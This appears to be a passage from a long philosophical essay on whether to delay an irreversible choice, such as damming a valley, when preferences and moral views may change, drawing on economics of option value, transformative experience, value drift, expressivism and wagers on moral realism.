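| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
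|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | not allowed |

If people flipped a coin only when they had no preference, the would-be coin flips should have split evenly when people had to choose, giving the more popular patient about 77% of the votes. That patient received 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues reject the idea that indecision is the same as random choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred the coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time.

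Most participants apparently leaned one way, but the experiment can't show whether they already had that leaning or formed it because they had to answer. Some may have had a clear view but not wanted the responsibility of acting on it, which is a common reaction to such choices in moral psychology studies.

Recent work on teaching people's moral views to computers treats this kind of instability as an engineering problem. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, study programs that choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, to learn her preferences from as few questions as possible. The programs assume that her preferences stay the same while she answers. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who, after some questions, simplified their view, made it more complicated, or replaced it.

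When the cases had only a few features, one of the two methods recovered quickly and still did better than asking questions at random. When the cases had many features and the change was drastic, neither method clearly beat random questions, because both relied on answers the simulated person had abandoned. These were computer simulations, so they don't show how often real people change their moral preferences partway through a survey. But they do show that methods that assume people are discovering their preferences can work poorly when people are still forming them.

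### From minutes to years

Alós-Ferrer and Granic's participants finished in about six and a half minutes, whereas a resident may have cared about wild places for thirty years. It would be rash to conclude from her response to a lottery, or even to a trolley problem, that this concern has no basis. People seem easiest to influence when they have no view yet. The resident has probably heard most of the arguments, knows how her opinion of the valley fits with her other values, and would notice if a survey led her to contradict it. Her views may be much less stable on something new, such as the builders' offer of a copied meadow.

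But the experiments that favour discovery also depend on conditions that are rare in moral life. Delaney and colleagues' participants saw a fruit's true value as soon as they bought one. In van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment, the people who grew consistent had feedback, and those without it often settled on answers that violate expected utility theory. Someone forming an opinion of a valley gets no such feedback, only her friends' reactions and sometimes her own regret, and both come partly from values that she and her neighbours already hold. After thirty years of practice without correction, she might be very sure of a view that she could as easily not have formed.

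It is also unclear whether the effects of single choices add up. A shift of 0.40 standard deviations after one choice could fade by the next morning, or it could grow each time a person acts on it. Someone who walks in the valley every Sunday makes that choice about 500 times in ten years, and no laboratory has run a comparable experiment.

A proper test would randomly assign similar people to different starting places and follow them for years. Researchers can't assign children to towns, but they can compare those who grew up beside lakes with those who grew up beside wild valleys. Even if each group loves the landscape it grew up with, the place may not have formed that preference. Their parents may have moved there because they already loved that landscape, and passed the taste on.

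## Waiting while preferences are being formed

If growing up beside a valley can make people love it, the town's ten years of waiting might produce the affection that leads it to save the valley. The earlier calculations used the later residents' rating of the valley as evidence of its worth. If waiting produced that rating, the council has to decide whose rating to use before it can calculate anything.

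### One valley, two ratings

Suppose again that the town is one resident, and that building the dam still yields 7 now or 6 later. This time she has walked in the valley and thought about it, and she is sure that she values it at 5. But she expects ten years of living beside it to change her. She is equally likely to end up valuing it at 10 and keeping it, or valuing it at 0 and building the dam for 6.

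By her present values, waiting has an even chance of leading to a valley worth 5 or a dam worth 6, for an average of 5.5. By the values she will hold when she chooses, the valley is worth 10 and the dam 6, for an average of 8. Building now is worth 7 by either set of values, because her opinion of electricity won't change.

When a biologist was going to settle the question, waiting was worth 8. Here it is worth 8 only to someone who accepts the later rating. By her present values, she loses 1.5 by waiting. She loses 1 by giving up the early electricity and 0.5 from the even chance that her later self will keep a valley she would rather have flooded.

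Suppose she gives weight w to her later values and 1 − w to her present ones. Today she values the valley at 10w + 5(1 − w) in the case where she comes to love it. Waiting is then worth 5.5 + 2.5w, and she does at least as well by waiting if w is at least 0.6.

| Weight on later values (w) | Worth of the valley if she comes to love it | Waiting yields | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
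| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

With a weight of 1, she trusts her later self as she would trust a biologist who is never wrong, and with a weight of 0, she treats her later self as a stranger who will control the valley. She can't determine the right weight from the arithmetic. Economists have mostly assumed a weight of 1 in their models, often without discussing it, while philosophers disagree about what it should be.

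### Leaving room for a later taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among sets of options from which a person will later pick one. A diner who books a restaurant chooses a menu today and a dish tomorrow. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much to her as the best dish on it. Kreps considered people who think a menu is at least as good as any shorter version of it, and who may prefer a menu of fish and steak both to fish alone and to steak alone. He proved that, under certain conditions, such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

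V(M) = Σ π(s) × max u(x, s),

where s stands for a taste she might turn out to have, π(s) for its probability, and u(x, s) for how good option x is by that taste. She takes the best option on the menu for each taste and averages the results.

For the resident, an open choice between valley and dam is worth 8, the dam alone is worth 6 and the valley alone 5. But this formula rates each option by the taste she will have later, so it gives her later self full weight (w = 1). If w were 0, she would value the open choice at only 5.5 and would prefer to have only the dam available, much as a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert. She prefers the open choice to the dam alone only if w is above 0.2. A resident with a w of 0.4 would therefore like to have the choice in ten years, but not enough to go without electricity for it.

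According to Sadowski's *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the standard versions of this theory also can't use a person's choices between menus to separate her possible tastes from how likely she thinks they are. For example, the resident might think there is a one-in-four chance that she will rate the valley at 20 and the dam at 12, and a three-in-four chance that she will rate them at 0 and 4. The open choice is again worth 8, the dam alone 6 and the valley alone 5. An observer couldn't tell whether she expected to fall in love with the valley or thought she probably wouldn't, but would love it intensely if she did. Sadowski's solution is to let her choice of menu depend on outside circumstances, which makes it possible to infer her beliefs.

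### Saving something for people with other tastes

Most economists who have modelled uncertain future preferences were thinking of later generations. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, point out that later generations may value nature more than we do, or may live in a more artificial world and like it.

In their simplest model, a planner manages a fixed stock of something like oil, and whatever one generation uses is gone. Society gets utility u(c) from using the stock at rate c. At some unknown date, tastes change for good: utility becomes (1 + α)u(c) with probability q, or (1 − β)u(c) with probability 1 − q. The planner values whatever is left at that date by the utility of the people who inherit it. What matters is the expected multiplier,

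Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If oil is equally likely to matter one and a half times as much or half as much, Γ is 1, and Beltratti and colleagues prove that the planner should use the oil as if tastes would never change. If the chance that oil will matter more rises to 60%, Γ is 1.1, and a planner who knows the date of the change should use less oil at first.

An even chance of a large change in tastes has no effect here, although the even chance of 10 or 0 mattered so much in the valley. Beltratti and colleagues explain that their planner is neutral about risk where preferences are concerned. A simpler reason is that multiplying everyone's enjoyment of oil by the same number doesn't alter the best way of using what is left. The later generation would pump at the same pace with either taste, so knowing its taste couldn't change the choice, and the option value is zero.

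The paper's second model is closer to the valley case. People now also get utility from the forest's existence, and only that part of their utility may change. The best policy keeps some of the forest forever, and uncertainty can make that amount larger or smaller, depending on the probabilities. If later people turn out to care little for the forest, they can still cut it down and enjoy the timber as much as anyone. The paper conjectures, but can't prove, that this favours conservation. The town has the same protection, since a later council that rates the valley at 0 can still build the dam for 6.

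Beltratti and colleagues interpret the change in two ways. It might be a change of taste between generations, or a discovery, for example that something in the forest is medically important. The mathematics is the same because the planner gives later valuations full weight in both cases. Someone who would defer completely to a medical discovery but only partly to a new fondness for trees would need a different policy for each.

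Even if we give our descendants' preferences full weight, expecting them to be greener doesn't always mean we should conserve more. Beltratti and colleagues assume that people's enjoyment of consumption doesn't depend on the state of the environment. In *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004) instead assume that extra consumption matters more to people when their surroundings are worse. They find that a society with poor prospects and a damaged environment may conserve more as a precaution, while one with good prospects may consume a great deal now as insurance against later deprivation. If preferences will change at a known date far in the future, the best policy is almost the same as it would be without the change until that date approaches.

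They also solve the simpler case, in which the enjoyments are separate and the date is unknown. The planner then acts as if society's concern for the environment were a weighted average of its present concern and its expected later concern. The weight on later concern is the yearly chance of a change divided by the sum of that chance and the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future benefits. With a discount rate of 3% and a 1% chance of a change each year, later concern gets a quarter of the weight. Though it resembles w, this weight merely reflects how long society will probably have to wait for later tastes to arrive, because the planner already judges later lives entirely by those tastes.

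### When the choice shapes the chooser

In all these models, tastes change for reasons the planner can't influence. The town's case is different because the residents' later fondness for the valley depends on whether it is still there. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the choices being modelled. *Endogenous Future Preferences and Conservation* (Cunha-e-Sá and Costa-Duarte, 2000) lets the uncertainty about future preferences depend on the state of the environment when the change occurs, and finds that the best policies are then less conservative. *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences* (Ayong Le Kama, 2012) assumes that a change becomes more likely as the resource runs low, as if people noticed what they had only when little was left.

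The valley example shows one way the case for waiting can weaken when people's tastes depend on what they live with. Suppose anyone who lives beside the lake long enough comes to rate the dam at 9 instead of 6. Building now is then worth 1 + 9 = 10 by later values. Waiting leads to the valley at 10 or the dam at 9, which averages 9.5. So even a resident who defers completely to her later self should build now. The gap is wider if she gives her later values a lower weight w, because building is worth 7 + 3w and waiting is worth 5.5 + 4w.

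So there is no single later self to defer to. If the town builds, its residents will mostly be glad that it did, and if it doesn't, half the time they will be glad that it didn't. In this example, the town can compare how glad they would be in each case because the ratings share a scale, but in practice the residents in either case would treat their own contentment as evidence that the town had chosen well.

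*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026, *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*) argues that this is a special problem for large interventions, because solutions that work for small ones, such as nudges, fail for policies on the scale that environmental economics deals with. This seems plausible for the dam. A planner who rearranges a canteen can ask the diners afterwards whether they would rather have been left alone, because most of what they care about will be the same as before. But ten years of living beside the lake may change what residents care about too much for their answer to settle whether the dam should have been built.

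### A change one can foresee

One way to choose w is to ask whether the change is predictable. Suppose the resident is sure that after ten years of walks she will rate the valley at 8. If she thought the walks would show her that it was worth 8, she could rate it at 8 today. If she knows this and still rates it at 5, she expects the walks to make her fonder of the valley rather than teach her what it is worth.

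If a person can foresee the direction in which her preferences will change, and doesn't think she should already change them that way, then the change is not learning by her own standards. London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle is based on the same idea. They also cite a related principle from Steele and Stefánsson, that rational people who expect to become aware of new possibilities should not expect their preference rankings to change.

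The test concerns the average change, not the most likely one. A resident who rates the valley at 5 might think a survey has a 90% chance of raising her rating to 5.5 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.5. Her expected rating after the survey is still 5, so the survey can count as learning even though she can predict that her rating will probably rise.

Failing this test is informative, but passing it proves little. The resident in the example passes because an even chance of 10 or 0 averages 5, her present rating. She would also pass if she were about to take a pill that randomly made people either adore or despise valleys, even though that change would not be learning.

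The pill fails Skyrms's stricter condition, which requires her to trust her later beliefs. To test this, she can suppose that she will end up rating the valley at 10 and ask what it is worth. If she thinks it is worth 10, she regards the change as learning. If she still thinks it is worth 5, she regards the change as something that will happen to her. With weight w her answer is 5 + 5w, so w measures how far she meets the condition, and she meets it fully only when w is 1.

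This doesn't mean she should ignore every change she can't regard as learning. Couples expecting a baby usually foresee that they will love it, and they plan for that love rather than treat it as an error. A host who asks her guests which of two dishes they like finds out something useful without finding out which dish is better. The resident can treat her later self like one of these guests, since that self will have to live beside whatever the town leaves. By waiting, she finds out her later self's tastes, which may be reason enough to keep the valley even though she is no closer to knowing whether it deserves to be kept.

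### The young Russian and his wife

People want to prevent some changes in their values. Value drift is a change in values that the person, before the change, would not endorse. Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals often fade with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as gone and of the older man as someone else.

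Years later the older man does ask. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and feel that the man now in front of her can't release her from it.

The nobleman gives his later ideals a weight of 0. A resident who did the same would build now, which is worth 7 to her. If the town couldn't afford to build for ten years, she would want a covenant forcing the later council to build even if it disagreed, because that is worth 6 to her and an open choice is worth only 5.5. A neighbour who rates the valley at 8 and fears that people will stop caring about it would want a covenant protecting it. Neither would see much point in leaving the decision to whoever sits on the council in ten years.

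The nobleman's arrangement can't distinguish two reasons for a change of mind. He might want to keep the land because he has grown comfortable. Or he might find out that the peasants would have to sell it at once to a worse landlord, in which case his younger self would have wanted his wife to consent. He would have done better to ask her to refuse unless his older self could give a reason that his younger self would have accepted. Similarly, the town could write a covenant that lapses if the snail turns up in the next valley, but not if opinion merely shifts. This approach works well for factual reasons but less well for a moral consideration that the young man never thought of, since there may be no fact about whether he would have accepted it.

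The example also shows that a single weight is too crude. The nobleman wouldn't ask his wife to keep brandy from him in old age just because he now prefers vodka. Most people readily defer to their later tastes but are reluctant to defer to their later ideals, and a fondness for a valley can involve both. Suppose the resident's later rating may exceed her present one by 5 points, with 3 coming from enjoyment of her walks and 2 from a new belief that wild places matter whether or not anyone enjoys them. If she counts the enjoyment in full and the belief not at all, the valley is worth 8 to her in the case where her rating rises. Waiting then yields 7, the same as building now.

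### Decisions that remake the person who decides

In "Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting" (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit asked whether people can make big decisions rationally. She defined a big decision as one that transforms the person and can't be undone, that they make knowing this, and that leaves the option they rejected on their mind. Emigrating and having a child are typical examples. She describes a man who put off having children because he had seen parenthood make his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became as boring as his friends, and was happy.

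On her account, the man has one consistent set of preferences before the decision and another after it, but there is no shared set from which to judge the change. Similarly, the resident can say that waiting is worth 5.5 to one self and 8 to another, but not which figure is right. Ullmann-Margalit thought that people often deal with this by drifting, taking small steps and never facing the decision as a whole. A town that waits risks doing the same. Each Sunday walk is a trivial choice, but together the walks may turn a population that would have built the dam into one that never will. Delay is then less neutral than it looks, because the residents live beside a meadow, not a lake, while their tastes are forming.

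Her view seems too pessimistic about the man with the child. Before deciding, he presumably cared about being happy as well as being interesting, and he could have asked happy parents whether they minded being dull. Preferences rarely change all at once, so a person can judge a choice by those that stay the same.

L. A. Paul objects in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that he couldn't have known what he was choosing. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that nobody can know what they are like without having had them. Some are personally transformative, meaning that they change what a person cares about most. Parenthood can be both, and so could becoming a vampire, her best-known example. Paul argues that someone who can't know what an outcome would be like for her can't assign it the value that decision theory requires. So Paul would deny that the resident is entitled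 to her even chance of 10 or 0.

One reply is that the resident can consult other people. If half of the newcomers to similar valleys fell in love with them and half were bored, she has grounds to give each outcome an even chance, even though she can't imagine either state. Richard Pettigrew replied along these lines in 2015, proposing that people treat their own future utilities as uncertain, as the town did with θ. Paul answers that a person who decides whether to have a child entirely from other people's survey answers has handed over a choice that ought to come from her own point of view. That is a serious objection when the choice is about a child, but it has less force for a council, which uses surveys all the time and has to decide for people whose points of view it can't share.

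Paul suggests that people choose transformative experiences partly for revelation, the value of finding out who they will become. If the resident valued this at 1.5 or more, it would make up for what she loses by waiting. But building the dam would also reveal who she becomes beside a lake. Waiting has an advantage here only because she could still try the lake afterwards, whereas building the dam first would rule out trying the meadow.

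### How much say to give a later self

None of this settles how a moral anti-realist should respond to the possibility that she will change her mind. Some effective altruists, who credit the idea to Ruairí Donnelly, suggest that she can interpret moral uncertainty as uncertainty about what her future self will value. A utilitarian who accepts that she might not be one in ten years may therefore give some weight now to the values she could come to hold, which amounts to choosing a w above 0.

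Others have tried to make sense of moral uncertainty for anti-realists without appealing to the future. The online essay *Value uncertainty* recommends speaking instead of uncertainty about what one values or prefers, and holds that much of the existing work on moral uncertainty still applies. Gloor, in *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, wants to replace the concept with metaethical uncertainty, under-defined values and deference to moral reflection. None of these three replacements forecasts what a person will end up valuing, and it isn't clear that they should, since her future values may depend more on her neighbours, income and age than on careful reflection.

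Donnelly's proposal also has a consequence that people with unusual values may dislike. They can expect their values to move towards the average, if only because most people's are closer to it. The only resident of a town who thinks that snails have rights would have to count her neighbours' indifference as partly her own future view. She doesn't regard this change as learning, because she can foresee its direction. She could accept the forecast and give it no weight, and the proposal contains no argument that this would be a mistake.

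In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew compares a person over time to a group that has to act together. Each self has its own utilities, and he proposes that the person maximize a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. He includes past selves partly because the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

Suppose that as a child the resident rated the valley at 8. She gives her past self a weight of 0.2 and her present and future selves 0.4 each. If she comes to love the valley, it is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. Waiting then yields the average of 7.6 and 6, which is 6.8, so she should build now. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her future self, the valley is worth 8.1, waiting yields 7.05, and she should wait.

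Pettigrew allows much freedom in setting the weights, so his theory often won't decide a close case like this one. It also requires comparing one self's units with another's. If the resident merely becomes more effusive with age, her later 10 may express the same liking as her present 5. This problem doesn't show up in the example because every self rates the dam at 6 and the early electricity at 1, so the scales match.

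Pettigrew thinks the weight a person gives another self can depend on how closely connected she is to it. This fits the nobleman, who disowns the man he may become. But suppose the resident applies it to every change. A later self whose values have changed a lot is less closely connected to her present one, even if they changed because she learned a lot, so she would discount the most instructive decade of her life most heavily. She can avoid this by first asking which changes she regards as learning, giving those full weight, and averaging over selves only for the rest.

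### Committing instead of waiting

So far, we have treated the resident's later values as things that happen to her. Ruth Chang thinks people can also make themselves who they are by choosing. Her "Transformative Choices" (2015) distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event, such as the experiences Paul describes, from choices in which the choosing itself transforms the person. She thinks only the second kind calls for a new way of thinking about rational choice.

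Chang's theory starts from hard choices, such as between a career in law and one in philosophy. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if they were exactly equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". The reasons the options provide don't decide between them, but a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one. Someone who commits herself to philosophy really has more reason to pursue it than she had before, while a friend with the same talents who commits herself to law has more reason to pursue law.

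If this is right, delay can be a loss. A resident who spends ten years waiting to see what she will come to care about has gone without the reasons she could have given herself on the first day. Suppose she loses commitments worth c by waiting, as well as the early electricity. (Chang doesn't express such reasons as amounts, so this is crude.) Waiting is now worthwhile only if 5.5 + 2.5w is at least 7 + c, so w must be at least 0.6 + 0.4c. If c is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.8. If c is more than 1, waiting is never worthwhile.

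Philosophers have long been suspicious of reasons that a person can create at will. In the 1980s, Michael Bratman warned against what he called bootstrapping, in which someone makes a foolish plan reasonable just by adopting it. Chang can answer that, on her theory, commitment creates reasons only when the options are already on a par, so nobody can create a good reason for poisoning the river by committing to it.

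The objection that commitment creates no new reason is harder to answer. In the 1970s, Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser pointed out that people constantly pick between things they have no reason to rank, such as identical tins of soup. Picking a tin doesn't create a reason to prefer it. A career is different, but perhaps only because of what follows the decision. The philosopher buys books, makes friends in the field and turns down other offers, and these give her ordinary reasons to carry on. It is also unclear what holds her to a commitment that comes from her own will. If she could create the reason by willing it, it seems that she could cancel it the same way.

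Chang would say that this misdescribes how commitment feels, and she has a point. People who have committed themselves to a spouse or a cause don't usually think of their devotion as switching costs. But how commitment feels is weak evidence about whether it creates reasons, because it would probably feel much the same if it only made people care more about the reasons they already had. The psychologists' finding that choosing tends to make people like what they chose a little more fits either account.

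Even if Chang is right, her view gives the town little reason to hurry. Commitment creates reasons only when the other reasons have run out, and the council can't know that they have until it has learned what it reasonably can about the silt, the snail and its own residents, so it should study first. A commitment to the valley is also easier to reverse than a commitment to the lake. The town can commit itself to the valley this year, put up signposts and teach its children the names of the sedges, and still build the dam later if it finds that it was wrong. If it builds the dam first, it can't get the valley back so easily.

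## What if nothing moral remains to be learned?

Suppose the town has finished its studies. The council knows how fast the reservoir would silt up and where the snail lives. The residents know what they care about and don't expect that to change. If their values still don't rank the valley against the dam, all they can do is choose, and they could do that as well tonight as in ten years.

Waiting can't help a town in this position. If it is going to build the dam, it only loses the electricity it would have had sooner, and if it is going to keep the valley, it has the same valley whether it decides now or later.

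### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who faced a choice like this during the Second World War. The Germans had killed the young man's brother in 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his mother had quarrelled with his father, who leaned towards collaborating with the Germans, and she lived only for her remaining son. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left he might achieve nothing, because he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

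Sartre told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent," because he thought no doctrine could make the choice for him. Christianity required him to love his neighbour, but didn't settle whether that meant his mother or the people fighting. Kant's ethics forbade treating anyone merely as a means, and he risked doing that to someone whichever he chose. The student decided to go by his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. But Sartre argues that only staying could show he loved her that much, so he couldn't use the feeling to decide. Asking a priest wouldn't help either, since some priests were in the resistance and others collaborated, and in picking one he would already have picked the advice.

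Sartre compares moral choice to painting. Nobody asks which picture an artist ought to paint, because there is no such picture until the artist has made it. On this view, a resident can't find out what the valley is worth by waiting, because its worth depends on a choice the resident hasn't yet made. Sartre adds that not choosing is also a choice, since if the student had put off deciding for a year, he would have spent that year with his mother.

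The student had more left to learn than Sartre suggests. He didn't know whether he could get through Spain, and he might have found out by waiting a few weeks. Sartre also seems to exaggerate how little a person can learn from his feelings. Even if deeds form feelings, the student could have looked back on years of his own deeds and considered how he had behaved when his mother needed him before.

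The philosopher Charles Taylor made a deeper objection in the 1970s. He argued that the student has a dilemma only because his mother and his country both already have a claim on him. If the student could invent his values, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that his mother or his country had no claim. This objection limits what the student can make up, but he may still have to decide for himself which claim comes first. If neither his values nor the facts settle this, Sartre is right that waiting won't either.

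It is much harder to know that one has reached this point. Many people in the fruit-buying experiment stopped looking too early, and a resident who thinks she has nothing left to learn might be making the same mistake about her values. Expressivists have tried to explain what kind of mistake that would be.

### Being wrong without moral facts

Simon Blackburn calls his version of expressivism quasi-realism. He tries to show that expressivists can still talk much as realists do. For example, they need to be able to say "I believe this, but I might be mistaken." According to Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, quasi-realists usually take a person who says this to be worried that some improvement in her outlook would lead her to give up the belief. A resident who favours the dam might change her mind if she learned more, imagined the drowned meadow more vividly, or noticed that she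 judged a similar case differently.

This gives her something to wait for, even if there are no moral facts. She only needs to think that some improvement may change her mind before the town has to decide, even if she doesn't know which one.

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that this explains many ordinary worries about being wrong, but argues that it fails for the most basic mistakes. Suppose the dam's promoter sees no worth in wild places, and no change that he would count as an improvement could make him see any. The resident can still think that he is wrong. But she can't consistently think that her own love of the valley is a mistake that no improvement would correct, because on Blackburn's account, to think that she might be mistaken is to think that some improvement would change her mind. Egan concludes that quasi-realism commits each of us to thinking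 that we can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though other people can.

In *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), Blackburn denies that he is committed to this. Egan suggests that Blackburn's way of explaining error is the only one open to a quasi-realist, but Ridge questions this. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) tries to weaken the complaint that the view makes people smug by examining what kind of vice smugness is. This approach seems promising. People are usually smug because they don't listen to critics or look for their own mistakes, and the resident can do both even if she can't say what it would mean for her to still be wrong afterwards. But this only makes the asymmetry that Egan pointed out less embarrassing, without removing it.

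The asymmetry is a problem for a theory of what moral judgments mean, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to wait. Egan says quasi-realists can't account for an error that no improvement would correct, and ten more years of study and thought wouldn't correct such an error, however philosophers describe it.

### How sure and how much

An expressivist also has to explain how someone can be partly sure of a moral view, and the value of waiting depends on the answer. One resident is certain that the valley is worth 5. Another thinks it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Both rate it at 5 on average, but only the second could gain by learning more, because the first would build a dam worth 6 whatever she heard. The two residents must therefore be in different states of mind, but if moral judgments are attitudes, it isn't obvious how those states differ.

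Michael Smith, whose theory of rightness resembles Lewis's account of value, raised this problem in 2002. He pointed out that moral judgments vary in how sure a person is (certitude), how much she thinks is at stake (importance), and how well her judgment would survive new information (robustness). A desire varies only in its strength and its stability. Stability can account for robustness, which leaves strength to account for both certitude and importance. A mild dislike of the dam could mean that a resident is sure it would be slightly wrong, or that she suspects it would be terribly wrong.

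James Lenman and Michael Ridge each responded with a theory that combines attitudes with ordinary beliefs. Roughly, a person approves of whatever a certain kind of ideal adviser would recommend, and she also has beliefs about what that would be. She can then be 60% sure that the adviser would strongly oppose the dam, as she might be 60% sure of rain. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that the problem remains, because the resident can doubt what the adviser would recommend but not whether his recommendations are right, and people do doubt this. Carlsmith's imagined self, who loved light bouncing between tiny mirrors, is an adviser someone might doubt.

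Andrew Sepielli tried to answer Smith without appealing to an adviser. He used Mark Schroeder's idea that someone who thinks an action wrong is "for" blaming people who do it. Being for something can come in degrees, and so can blame. A resident who suspects the dam would be a terrible wrong is weakly for blaming the council heavily, and one who is sure it would be a small wrong is strongly for blaming it a little. The strength of being for represents certitude and the amount of blame represents importance, which gives the two scales Smith required.

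Bykvist and Olson replied that Sepielli still has trouble turning degrees of being for something into numbers that behave like probabilities. The town needs such numbers to calculate the value of waiting, because the chance of 10 and the chance of 0 must add up to one. If expressivists can't provide them, they can still ask whether to wait, but they can't apply the formula for option value to their moral doubts. They could apply it to everything else, including the silt, the snail and their forecasts of their own later opinions.

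### A chance that realism is true

The council may be unsure whether there are moral facts. Suppose there is a chance p that the valley's worth is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone values, and that ten years of thought would reveal it. In that case, as before, the worth is equally likely to be 10 or 0. If there is no such fact, there is nothing to reveal, and the residents go on valuing the valley at 5.

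If the fact comes to light, the town can expect 8 from waiting. If not, it builds the dam ten years late, for 6. So waiting yields

8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p.

Waiting has a higher expected value than the 7 from building now only if p exceeds one half. A council that puts p at 20% can expect 6.4 from waiting and should build. The formula is the same for an expressivist council that takes p to be the chance that some improvement in its outlook would settle the valley's worth at 10 or 0.

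The calculation averages the possible valuations, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. Dietrich and Jabarian call this rule Standard Expectationalism and compare it with a more cautious one, maximin, which rates an option by its lowest possible value. Under maximin the town should build now whatever p is, because building guarantees 7 and waiting might yield only 6. They also point out that averaging assumes a gain of 1 means the same whichever valuation is correct, and they call this kind of assumption strong and debatable. Some people reject the assumption here because they think choices matter more if realism is true.

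### Betting on realism

Derek Parfit wrote that if all facts were natural facts, he and other philosophers who had asked what matters would have wasted much of their lives. If that is right, the council might as well ignore the possibility that realism is false, since nothing it did would matter in that case. Building now then counts for 7p and waiting for 8p, so waiting is better for any p above zero, even one in a million. According to Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Eliezer Yudkowsky held a version of this wager about superintelligence in 1997, and some effective altruists in Oxford have defended it since.

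Milder versions of the wager assume that everything matters more under realism, say k times as much. Suppose that, before this weighting, waiting gains 1 if realism is true and loses 1 if it is false. If p is the probability that realism is true, waiting is better when kp is more than 1 − p, that is, when p is more than 1/(1 + k).

| How much more choices matter if realism is true | Waiting is better if p is more than |
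|---|---|
| No more | 50% |
| Twice as much | 33% |
| Ten times as much | 9% |
| They matter only if it is true | 0% |

So the answer depends as much on k as on the chance that realism is true, and it is hard to see how the council could determine k.

Reducing Suffering first replies that moral realism is too confused an idea to bet on. It offers a parody in which praying to an all-loving square circle would do infinitely more good than anything else, so everyone should pray just in case. This reply works if one is certain that realism makes no sense. But someone who is only fairly sure still gives realism a small probability p, which is all the wager needs. The parody does show that anyone can make an absurd idea look worth betting on by claiming that enough depends on it.

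In an essay about the wager, Carlsmith asks what else it would commit people to. He imagines that Martha, an angel who knows the truth about metaethics, offers someone a deal. If there are moral facts that can't be reduced to facts about the natural world, she will give him $100. If there are none, she will burn him, his family and a hundred children alive. By the wager's reasoning, someone who gives such facts a 1% chance and thinks nothing matters without them should accept, because he expects to gain a dollar and lose nothing that matters. Carlsmith thinks this is a terrible deal.

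He also considers someone with less extreme views, who thinks there is a 10% chance that realism of this kind is true, a 1% chance that things matter without it, and an 89% chance that nothing matters. One button saves one life if realism is true, and the other saves nine lives if it is false. In expectation, the first button saves 0.1 lives that matter and the second saves 0.09. This person's views therefore imply that they should press the first button, although the second has a 90% chance of saving nine people.

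Carlsmith thinks the mistake is to treat nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what matters, as a reason to be indifferent. If there is no fact that a resident should love the valley, there is also no fact that she shouldn't, and she would probably go on loving it. When the council counts that case as zero, it ignores something she would give up a great deal to protect. This objection seems right, and one can accept it without rejecting nihilism. Carlsmith allows that for a person who would otherwise fall into despair, accepting the wager is better than giving up on everything.

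### Gloor's mountains

Gloor thinks a version of the wager works, but only for some people. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he pictures complete moral views as mountains. If realism is true, there is a single mountain that anyone with a clear view would recognize. If realism is false, there are several, and a reasonable person could choose any of them. Someone who sees several and feels that any choice would be arbitrary loses nothing by looking for longer, since there may turn out to be only one. Someone who has already found her mountain would have to give it up to search again with an open mind, which is a real loss if she is right that there are several.

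Gloor argues that this loss would be as bad as missing the moral truth if there were one. With or without a moral truth, a person with a conviction finds certain features of doing good so compelling that she wants to organize her life around them. Whether realism is true depends on whether other careful thinkers would find the same features compelling, which is a fact about them and doesn't change how much weight her conviction has. So k is 1, and people with convictions have to decide based on how likely they think realism is.

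This depends on what Gloor means by realism, which is roughly that careful thinkers would converge on one view. Someone who believes in moral facts beyond the natural world will say that these facts could make a conviction correct, no matter how many people shared it. Gloor discusses the wager on such facts separately and rejects it as question-begging.

Gloor also argues that moral uncertainty is in tension with confidence in realism. If someone can't tell what morality requires, it is unclear how they can be sure that there is a fact to find. One reply is that someone can be sure there is a large grey animal behind the bushes without knowing whether it is a hippo or a rhino. Mathematicians are also sure that either every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes or some aren't, though nobody has proved which. Gloor answers that mathematics has agreed methods for settling questions and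 moral philosophy doesn't, so morality may be no more definite than it now appears.

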